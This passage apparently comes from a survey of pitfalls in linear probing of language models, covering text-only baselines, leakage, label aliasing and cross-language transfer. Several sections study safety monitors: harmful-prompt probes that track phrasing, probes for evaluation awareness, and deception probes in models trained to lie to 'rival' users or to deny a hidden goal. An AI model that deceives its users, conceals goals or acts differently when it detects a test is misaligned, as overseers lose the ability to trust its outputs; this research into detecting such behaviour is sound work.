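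A classifier trained only on the text can score nearly as high as a probe. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. A classifier based on word counts reached 54.6%. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophantic responses with a text classifier. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the text classifier's AUROC was 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe's. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only if it beats both a text classifier and the rule of always guessing the most common label.

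A lead of a few points is harder to achieve when the baseline is already at 90% than when it is at 50%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each probe between two reference points. The floor is the share of the target's variance that the best possible predictor could explain from a simple description of the input:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

Here T is the quantity the probe predicts and O is the simple description, such as counts of words and short character strings. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. The difference between the two is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

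U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For labels such as true and false, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance. If the emotion probe's ceiling is 100%, its U is 9/45.4, or about 0.20, so it closes about a fifth of the gap between the accuracy of word counts and the ceiling.

The ceiling matters because a probe's score can fall on new data even if the representation is as good as before. Garg shows this with small transformers that estimate an effect by combining several noisy studies, a task simple enough that the ceiling and floor can be calculated exactly. Once sampling noise dominated the studies, the score of a probe for their combined precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The new data contained less information about the target, but the model still represented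 most of it.

Nobody can calculate the ceiling for statements about the world, because recognising a true statement takes knowledge that isn't in its text. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for published language-model probes. This makes U too low, while a text classifier that misses some cues makes U too high, so the values of U are approximate.

### Which published results hold up

Wording does not explain the best-known transfer of truth probes. Garg trained text classifiers on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons and tested them on their statements about Spanish translations. The classifiers' accuracy was 0.49, no better than guessing, while the published probes scored 0.97 in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models. U is therefore 0.48/0.51, or 0.94. When trained on city statements and their negations and tested on negated translation statements, the text classifier scored 0.50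 and the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99.

This is good evidence against a wording artifact, which should have produced a score near 0.5. But the floor accounts only for cues that a simple classifier can learn from the fitting examples, not for the plausibility of a sentence, which a language model learns in pretraining. The transfer to negated translations is more convincing evidence against a plausibility probe, because such a probe should fail there.

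High accuracy within a single dataset can be weak evidence that a probe detects truth. Text alone predicts truth at close to chance in most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but it reaches 0.99 for "larger than" statements and 0.97 for "smaller than" statements. A probe fitted and tested on either of those two datasets could therefore score well by relying on the wording.

For two other transfers, the floor is below chance. In one, a text classifier fitted on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scored 0.00. A plausible explanation is that statements ending in "than" and a small number are usually true in the first set and false in the second, so a rule learned from the first set gives wrong answers on the second. Garg doesn't compute U in such cases. With a floor of 0.00, a probe that guessed at random would score 0.5 and seem to recover half the headroom.

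On this transfer, the 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.07 and the 70-billion-parameter model's scored 0.55. The score of 0.07 fits the opposite truth directions that Marks and Tegmark inferred for the smaller model, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the probe learned which numbers go with "true".

The second case is the transfer from city statements to their negations, where the floor is 0.35. The negated dataset repeats every city and country pair with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so a classifier that has memorised the pairs gets the negated statements wrong. A linear text classifier that had not memorised the pairs scored 0.47. The published probes scored 0.75 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.37 in the larger one. The 0.37 could come from memorised pairs or from the polarity-dependent direction that Bürger and colleagues described, and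 comparing it with the baseline doesn't show which.

Garg also found that text explains much of several other published results:

- Gurnee and Tegmark had reported that Llama 2 represents the locations of places. Spelling alone explains 61% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world, but the 70-billion-parameter model's probe explains 91%, or 77% of the headroom. For places in New York City, spelling explains 33% and the probes 22% and 36%. Borough names and numbers in the place names could account for all of that.
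- Othello-GPT is a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, where players capture discs by flipping them. A classifier that knows who placed each disc but ignores the flips predicts whether a square is black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. A linear probe manages 74%. When the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, the probe reaches 99% and the text-based classifier 81%.
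- Chen and colleagues had reported that probes can identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2's activations. The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, and text classifiers scored between 0.92 and 0.98.

Language models wrote the conversations in the last example by playing users with a given attribute, so the text reveals the attribute by design. The text classifiers relied partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained them on GPT-3.5 conversations and tested them on Llama 2 conversations, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 for the three attributes with data from both models.

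A high floor doesn't prove that a probe uses the wording. A model could represent its user's age well even when the text also reveals it, and if the probe and a text-only classifier both score 0.98, we can't tell from the scores whether the probe relies on the wording. A more sensitive test is to fit one classifier on the text features and another on the text features plus the activations, then compare their accuracy. In Othello-GPT, adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 for black and white but raised it by 0.180 for "mine" and "theirs".

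### Harmful requests recognised by their phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes meant to detect malicious prompts. Using Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, they trained each probe to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how strongly each word or short phrase is associated with harmful prompts, was between 84% and 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

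The probes missed most harmful prompts from other collections. Depending on the model and the training data, they caught 0% to 31% of the requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench. A threshold set too high for the new data can explain part of such a failure, but not the worst cases. One probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the HarmBench requests and about 10% of a new set of harmless prompts, so any threshold low enough to catch a single HarmBench request would flag at least that share of the harmless ones. That probe had learned to separate a collection of forbidden questions from a collection of ordinary instructions, so it may have classified instructions as harmless.

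To test the role of phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with harmless content while keeping its structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes fitted on the original harmful prompts labelled only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned prompts from two of the collections, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them as harmless. XSTest includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of its safe prompts as harmful.

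The result on cleaned prompts is strong evidence that the probes depend on phrasing, although some of the cleaned prompts may read like misspelled harmful ones. This is because GPT-4o's instructions were to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". The recovery after rephrasing is weaker evidence than it appears, because these probes label most unfamiliar text as harmless, including real harmful requests. A fuller test would be to rephrase the harmful requests in the same way and check whether the probes still flag them.

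The models may still have a general representation of harmfulness. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections of prompts. The information was available to the models, but the training data let the probes succeed without using it.

### Evaluation prompts recognised by their layout

Some language models can tell when someone is testing them, and researchers have used probes to look for this evaluation awareness inside them. These probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose by adding the missing combinations. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user prompts as benchmark questions, and the opening lines of dialogues from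 MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning, served as casually phrased evaluation prompts.

The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and user prompts only. The paired probe learned from all four kinds, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
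|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe follows layout almost completely. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user prompts used for training. Formality doesn't either, because the probe classified almost none of the user prompts as evaluation after they were rewritten in an academic tone but kept their free-form layout.

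The paired probe seems to detect the context rather than the layout, but it was trained and tested on an 80/20 split of the same four sources, so it could pass by recognising lines from MuTual and questions from particular benchmarks. The opening line of a casual dialogue contains little to show that it comes from a test, so a score of 100% on those lines suggests that the probe may be identifying their source. To find out, an experimenter would have to leave a whole source out of training and test the probe on it.

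The standard probe's answers on the rewritten prompts also may not be wrong. A user's question with four answer options looks like a test, and a model might take it for one. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked models themselves to classify Devbunova's prompts. The best reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491, because it also judged by format. The standard probe may therefore have measured the model's own judgement accurately, even though that judgement tracks layout instead of the prompt's real origin. Whether the probe is right depends on which of the two the label is supposed to mean, the model's judgement or the prompt's real origin.

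Nayan and colleagues argue that a representation of context persists when the format changes. They fitted probes on prompts from a situational-awareness benchmark and tested them on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The probes' AUROC stayed at or above 0.98, even though the rewrites lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. But rewriting keeps a prompt's subject matter, so the probes could have relied on differences in topic between the two classes. When the probe direction came from separate contrastive prompts, the highest AUROC on the same benchmark was 0.86. Nayan and colleagues recommend that any claim of evaluation awareness pass a test across formats.

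### Which controls detect a cue

The best-known control for probes was designed to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising words, which is a different problem from shared wording or format. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every distinct word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For parts of speech in the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

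A control with random labels can't reveal a cue that agrees with the real label, because randomizing the labels also breaks the cue's connection to them. In the "reportedly" example, a control probe with shuffled labels would score about 50%, so the probe that reads one word would have a selectivity of 40 points. Similarly, the emotion study's shuffled-label control scored 10.6%, close to chance, although word counts alone reached 54.6%.

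Selectivity can also be misleading in the other direction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting learned the random labels with 74% accuracy. That would make it the least selective probe tested, but another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Selectivity is still commonly used. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it to measure whether a concept is decodable.

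A control task can detect a cue if the experimenter builds it around that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could predict the outcome from position alone. The control shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved the link between position and label. Probes trained on the real labels still outperformed the control probes, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the "reportedly" example, the experimenter would shuffle labels separately among statements with and without the word. The control probe would then also score 90%, and a probe that relied on the word would have zero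 selectivity.

Minimal pairs remove cues from the training data instead. The two examples in each pair differ only in what changes the label. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair suggested ordinary use and the other an evaluation, for example by mentioning a benchmark. This excludes layout differences like those in Devbunova's standard data, but the probe could still be detecting words such as "benchmark" and "test".

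Ding and Zhang (2026) avoided that problem in *Causal Tongue-Tie* by using the same words in both members of a pair. One prompt asks whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A, so a classifier that only counts words can't tell them apart. They also never split a pair between the fitting and test data. Otherwise, a probe could memorise one member and get the other wrong, as the text classifier did with Marks and Tegmark's cities.

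Rewriting the test examples shows whether a probe depends on a particular feature of form, but it can also introduce new cues. In some of Devbunova's first rewrites, the rewriting model had filled in answers. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before those answers were removed and 94% to 95% afterwards.

The clearest test uses data in which the cue and the concept predict opposite labels. On the reversed "reportedly" data, a probe that detects the word scores 10%, while one that detects falsehood keeps its accuracy. Ding and Zhang fitted probes on causal questions where the evidence in the prompt agreed with common sense, then tested them on 80 questions where it did not, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe for common sense would have got nearly all of them wrong. The probes scored at least 96.9% in all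 eight models, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. The main drawback is that the test's designer has to know which cue to reverse.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used a conflict test on probes that predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right. On 920 ordinary requests, probes in four models scored between 92.5% and 94.8%. Three text-only baselines, including one that used sentence embeddings from another neural network, scored between 83% and 86%.

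A further test used 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. The baselines fell to between 36% and 39%, and the probes to between 58% and 62%.

The results support Choo and colleagues' conclusion that the probes detect more than the cues their baselines use. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's lead over the best baseline grew from 8 points on ordinary requests to 22 on misleading ones. But if the highest possible score is 100%, the probe closed 57% of the gap between the best baseline and that ceiling on ordinary requests, and only 36% on misleading ones. The misleading requests may be harder, or the probe may also rely partly on wording. GPT-5 wrote these requests, so a probe could pass the test while relying on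 a kind of misleading cue that GPT-5 didn't produce.

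## Labels that coincide with another variable

Two other problems can remain after an experimenter has removed every cue from the wording. In *leakage*, information about the test labels reaches the fitted probe, usually because the fitting and test data aren't properly separated. In *label aliasing*, two different labels agree on every fitting example, so it's impossible to tell from the data which one the probe learned. A better split of the same data can fix leakage but not aliasing, because the aliased labels coincide in every part of the data.

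### Leakage

Suppose a dataset contains 500 statements with labels chosen by coin flip, and each statement appears twice, once with a full stop and once without. A random split puts 80% of the 1,000 rows in the fitting set. About 80% of the test rows then have a near-copy with the same label in the fitting set. A probe that memorises the fitting set classifies those rows correctly and is right on about half of the rest, so its accuracy is about 90% even though the labels are random. Another random split of the rows would give about the same result. Accuracy falls to about 50% if the split is made by statement, so that both copies stay together.

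In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their broad definition of leakage includes predictors that stand in for the outcome, such as blood-pressure medication when predicting high blood pressure.

Leakage usually raises a score, but it can lower one. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts a model's memory. The data held two versions of each question, one with a contradictory passage and one without. When Yen split the rows at random, the layer 8 probe was right 24% of the time, because many test rows had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training set. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised its accuracy to 56%.

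Test labels can also leak through the choice of layer. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports each probe's AUROC at its best-performing layer. If the same data are used to choose the layer and score the probe, the score will tend to be too high. The choice of layer made a large difference in a further test by Yen, in which a model had to break a biography into separate claims and the probe had to tell whether the model had copied an altered year or restored the true one from memory. The AUROC was 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22. Random directions at layer 28 mostly scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same 170 claims, so even a high score could easily be luck. After correction for the 21 layers tested, only layer 28 beat random directions, and only under two of three ways of drawing them. Choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring the probe on another avoids this leak.

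### One label with two meanings

In the "reportedly" example, a tenth of the statements broke the link between the word and the label, so the data contained some evidence against the cue. With aliasing, the two variables match in every example, so there is no such evidence. If a dataset contains only true and false statements, "true" and "not false" are the same label. They differ for a statement such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which is neither true nor false because the places are invented. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added statements of this kind and fitted separate probes for true, false and neither in 16 models. They concluded that truth and falsehood are not simply opposite ends of one axis, an assumption built into probes fitted on two classes.

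Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which truth coincides with something more troubling for a safety monitor. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

| User | True bit | Answer to give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
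| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the main version, the model replies with one of two letters, and the mapping between letters and bits changes on every trial, so the letter can't be predicted from the true bit alone.

A truth probe fitted only on ally trials, perhaps because only honest examples are available, has the same weights as a probe fitted for the answer, because "true bit" and "answer to give" are the same label on those trials. It can fail on rival trials in the same way that a truth probe fitted on affirmative statements fails on negated ones. For example, if the first entry of an activation tracks the true bit and the second tracks the answer, ally activations could be (2, 3) when the bit is 1 and (−2, −3) when it is 0. The difference of means then points along (2, 3). A rival trial with bit 1 has activation (2, −3) and scores −5, and one with bit 0 scores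 5, so the AUROC is 0 even though the first entry still separates the two bits perfectly.

The probe's AUROC for the true bit on rival trials also determines its AUROC for the answer. The first is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 outscores a random trial with bit 0, counting a tie as half. To compute the second, we keep the same scores but swap the classes, since a rival should hear 1 exactly when the bit is 0. The result is the chance that a random trial with bit 0 outscores a random trial with bit 1. In every pairing one trial wins or the two tie, so the chances add up to 1:

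AUROC(answer) = 1 − AUROC(true bit)

This equation follows from the labels and holds whatever the model does. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer. A probe that tracks the answer would produce these numbers even in a model that represents the truth well, so the low AUROC for truth doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost it.

### What the game found

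Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, and the trained model lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three. This mixed probe can't be just a weighted sum of the user's role and the answer to give, because no such sum separates the true bits in the table above. In four other models trained to near-perfect play, the ally-fitted probe scored at most 0.056 and the mixed probe scored 1.000.

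Aliasing makes it unclear which variable a probe tracks, but the probe may still track the intended one. Two models in the same study learned to give rivals one constant answer, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. In a similar earlier experiment, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. Probes fitted only on Alice's prompts could have learned either the correct answer or the model's next output. In the middle layers, their readings usually matched the correct answer on Bob's prompts too, while later layers were less predictable. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes likewise tracked the true bit at middle layers and reversed only at later ones.

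The mixed probe was fitted on about 700 examples and the ally-fitted one on about 350, which weakens the comparison between the two kinds of probe. More ally examples could not have separated the two labels, but they might have changed which direction the fit found. We know that the true bit was still readable, but without a comparison at equal size, we don't know how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

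A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. The true bit and the stated bit match on every trial, with allies and rivals alike. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model must infer the bit by comparing two quantities, such as the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model told to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was not reading a copied token. But that model lied on only about half of the rival trials, and three attempts to train a model to deceive about an inferred bit failed. The most striking result, in which the truth probe reads almost exactly backwards in a model that lies every time it is meant to, has so far been shown only for a bit stated in the prompt.

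### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare prompts, training stages or models often fit a new probe for each one. If a new probe scores worse, the representation may have changed, or the probe may have learned a different one of the several variables that coincide with the label.

In the earlier example, suppose that the ally activations under a reference prompt are (3, 1) and (−3, −1), so the fitted probe is (3, 1). A new prompt changes the activations to (2, 3) and (−2, −3), and a refitted probe becomes (2, 3). Both probes classify every ally trial under the new prompt correctly. On a rival trial with bit 1 and activation (2, −3), the old probe scores 6 − 3 = 3 and the refitted one scores 4 − 9 = −5. On the same rival activations, the AUROC for truth is 1 with the old probe and 0 with the refitted one.

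Jayabahu observed nearly the same thing in Llama 3.1 8B, using fixed weights and 15 system prompts with different instructions for treating rivals. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe, fitted under one reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. The frozen probe's high scores suggest that none of the wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. On the prompt with the largest gap, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but the refitted one scored 0.080 on rival trials and the frozen one 0.986. Differences in the model's behaviour don't explain the spread in the refitted scores, because the model lied to rivals about 80% of the time under two prompts whose refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

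Changing the labels alone can have a similar effect. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, refitted probes on the same activations after moving some statements that were neither true nor false into the "true" class. They checked which held-out true statements each probe still classified as true. The activations were identical, so any difference had to come from the fit. Relabelling statements about invented things generally changed the classifications more than relabelling statements from well-known fiction.

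A frozen probe can fail on a new task even when the variable can still be decoded from the model. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes fitted on stated bits unchanged to inferred bits, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the inferred bits reached 1.000. A claim of universality depends on whether the same probe still works as well as whether the variable can be decoded, and a paper that reports only frozen scores or only refitted ones can't distinguish the two. The frozen score is also weak evidence of whether the activations changed. In the experiment with 15 prompts, they changed but the frozen direction still worked.

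### Why another dataset may not help

If the label coincides with the same other variable in two datasets, a probe can transfer perfectly from one to the other without showing which variable it detects. For example, a probe for truth and a probe for the answer would both succeed on ten sets of ally trials, even if each set covered a different topic. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1 for each set, so it is still 1 for all ten combined.

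In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five language models, an "honest" copy on correct answers and a "dishonest" copy on wrong ones. Probes separated the two copies' activations almost perfectly on TruthfulQA. The same probes, without retraining, had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, in four of the five models. But in both datasets, every activation labeled "dishonest" came from the dishonest copy, so the probes may have detected which copy produced the activation rather than dishonesty. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe could tell those apart too, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer.

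Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely separate from this fingerprint of fine-tuning, because the honesty and fingerprint directions had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. That is weak evidence, since each round of fine-tuning may leave a different fingerprint, and the one that distinguishes the honest copy from the dishonest copy need not resemble the one that distinguishes two unrelated copies. The honesty direction also dropped to an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions, which neither explanation predicts.

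Labels can mislead even when they coincide with another variable only most of the time. A model usually judges its correct answers to be correct and its wrong ones to be wrong, so a probe for correctness may instead detect the model's judgement. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct. A correctness probe should score correct answers that the model rejected higher than wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu fitted difference-of-means probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes scored the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.87 for that reversed order.

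Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement, using all four combinations of the two. The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight tests, and also to MMLU and TruthfulQA. The correctness direction scored below 0.5 everywhere. The models could still have a transferable representation of correctness, because if the two directions partly overlap and self-judgement affects the activations more strongly, a difference of means for correctness will still rank the conflicting cases by self-judgement. A fit that corrects for the overlap, as logistic regression can, might do better. Lu also kept only questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly and had judged with confidence, so the results don't show how often correctness and self-judgement conflict in ordinary use.

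### Building data that separates the labels

The solution is to add the missing combinations, as Devbunova did for layout and purpose. With one rival variable, this means filling all four cells of a two-by-two table, as in the ally and rival game. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) does this for much of a large dataset of lies. It takes conversations that contain a truthful or a false answer and adds a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?", with the reply "Yes" or "No". The label records whether this final reply is false. "Yes" is false after a false answer, and "No" is false after a truthful one. Neither the reply nor the honesty of the first answer predicts the label by itself, so a probe has to relate the two.

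They also tested two fine-tuned models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though one of them does have it and is lying. The transcripts have the same structure, so a monitor that reads only the text cannot tell which model is lying. The label coincides with the model that produced the activations, as it did for Zolfaghari, but the probes were not fitted on these labels, so they could not have learned the fingerprint.

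Before fitting anything, a researcher can measure how often two labels agree. Some deception probes learn to tell an instruction to be honest from an instruction to deceive, in the hope of detecting lies. If half the examples carry each instruction, the label "told to deceive" agrees with the label "lied" at the rate

γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of replies that are lies under that instruction, among trials where deceiving would require a lie. In Jayabahu's game, Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was about 0.785. Gemma 2 9B obeyed both instructions every time, so γ was 1 and no analysis of those trials could have separated the two labels.

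The amount of data a test needs also depends on this rate. To expect at least 25 examples on which the labels disagree, a researcher needs 25/(1 − γ) trials, which is about 116 when γ is 0.785 and 2,500 when it is 0.99. When γ is 1, no amount of data is enough, and the researcher has to change the task or the instructions. Twenty-five examples is only the minimum for attempting the test, and a score based on so few would be imprecise.

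For deception, the missing examples are the hardest to get. Mixed fitting requires lies that someone has already identified, and a developer may have none from a model that has never been caught lying. A developer can easily collect lies by instructing the model to lie, but then lying again coincides with being told to lie.

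## Agreement between languages inside one model

Translating a dataset changes nearly every word but preserves the meanings and labels. Most large language models can process many languages, so researchers can fit a probe on English statements and run it unchanged on the Chinese versions, without a map between activation spaces. If false English statements tend to contain the word "reportedly", a classifier that relies on that string can't use it in the Chinese text. A probe that still separates true from false statements in Chinese seems to represent the concept.

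The test is weaker than it looks because translation preserves the cues. The Chinese text will contain a Chinese word for "reportedly", and if the model represents the two words alike, the probe receives the same cue in both languages. A wording-only baseline fitted on English would score about 0.5 on the Chinese text, wrongly suggesting that wording did not contribute to the probe's success. Fitting the baseline on the Chinese text would expose the cue.

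### What survives translation

Some surface features come through translation almost unchanged. Names and numerals usually keep their form between languages with the same script. Translation also preserves question marks and keeps long sentences long. Related languages share cognates, such as English "night" and German "Nacht", and a model may split these into some of the same subword tokens.

Translating a dataset also preserves the original author's choice of examples. The 1,500 claims in *Fair Fact-Checking* exist in eight languages, and 73% of them concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages. The Portuguese version of "Colorado shares border with Wyoming" keeps both names. Neighbouring places presumably appear together often in text of any language, so a probe that detects familiar pairs of names could do well in all eight. False claims whose names also often occur together,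 such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", would test for this.

Each of these explanations needs its own control:

| What can survive | Control |
|---|---|
| Translated cue words | Fit a wording-only baseline in the target language |
| Names and numerals | Use each one equally often in both classes |
| Punctuation and length | Match them across classes and test a length-only classifier |
| Cognates and shared tokens | Compare languages with different scripts and dissimilar words |
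| The choice of examples | Have native speakers write new ones |
| The examples themselves | Keep all translations of an example on one side of the split |
| Effects of joint training | Compare models that each learned a single language |

Keeping translations together matters because a translated test example is a near-copy of the original. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested probes that predict whether a model has answered a question correctly. Singh wrote the test questions in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, by replacing some content words in 2,242 Hindi items with English ones. Probes fitted on Hindi had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on Hinglish, while those fitted on English had 0.88 to 0.94. Singh suggests that the Hindi probes benefited from the shared script and grammar.

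The Hindi probes were also fitted on the Hindi version of every test item. In four of six comparisons they scored higher than probes fitted on Hinglish itself, whose training data included no version of their test items and was a third smaller. The scores are also fragile because correct answers were rare. Mistral 7B answered only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi questions correctly, so a few items can change its AUROC noticeably.

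Success in several languages may be weaker evidence that a concept representation is universal when those languages are closely related. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that three models represented most languages along largely separate directions, but that the remaining overlap depended on how closely the languages were related. Transfer from English to French, Spanish and Italian is therefore probably closer to one independent test than to three.

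### Controls for script and spelling

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) applied several of these controls to NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The study recorded how the model's encoder, which reads the source text, represented the words for 101 basic concepts, such as water, night and dog, in 135 languages. It then divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. Shuffling the concept labels within each language gave a ratio of 1.01.

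When the model read each word on its own, the ratio was only 1.15. Much of the distance between translations came from a constant offset shared by all the words in a language. After Mathewson subtracted each language's average activation, the ratio rose to 2.46. Such an offset doesn't change a linear probe's AUROC within a language, but it can make the probe's threshold wrong for that language.

A shared context can create some of the agreement. When Mathewson placed each word in the English sentence "I saw a … near the river", the uncorrected ratio was 2.25 instead of 1.15. Many studies give a model the same instructions, chat format or answer words in every language, so their similarity scores may partly measure that shared text.

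Shared spelling does not explain the result. When Mathewson compared only languages with different scripts, the ratio for single words was 2.60, slightly higher than for all languages. The study also measured spelling similarity among 92 languages in the Latin alphabet. It divided the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one word into the other by the length of the longer word, then subtracted the result from one. "Night" and "Nacht" differ by two edits out of five letters, so their similarity is 0.6. In a regression, a concept's average spelling similarity explained 1.2% of the variation in how closely its translations agreed. The regression tests only whether spelling explains why translations agree more for some concepts than for others, so the comparison across scripts is better evidence that translations agree for reasons other than spelling.

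Loanwords show how much the measured agreement depends on the choice of words. For modern terms such as "coffee", "radio" and "internet", the average cosine similarity between translations was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the basic concepts. Their spellings were also twice as similar. When Mathewson replaced these terms with nouns that languages borrow less often, such as "hammer" and "basket", agreement dropped to 0.78.

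Differences in token count can also look like differences in meaning. Concrete nouns from the basic list agreed more closely across languages than other concrete nouns did, but the model also split them into fewer tokens, 1.73 on average compared with 2.21. Once Mathewson accounted for this difference, being on the list no longer predicted agreement, so the closer agreement does not show that the listed concepts are more universal.

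None of these controls addresses joint training. Meta trained one encoder to translate among all the languages, which rewards it for representing translations alike. The agreement could therefore come from that objective, and separately trained models might not show it, which is why the experiments with single-language models matter. The reason for the agreement makes little difference to someone who wants to run an English probe on Chinese text in the same model, as long as the representations agree on the concept in question.

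### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

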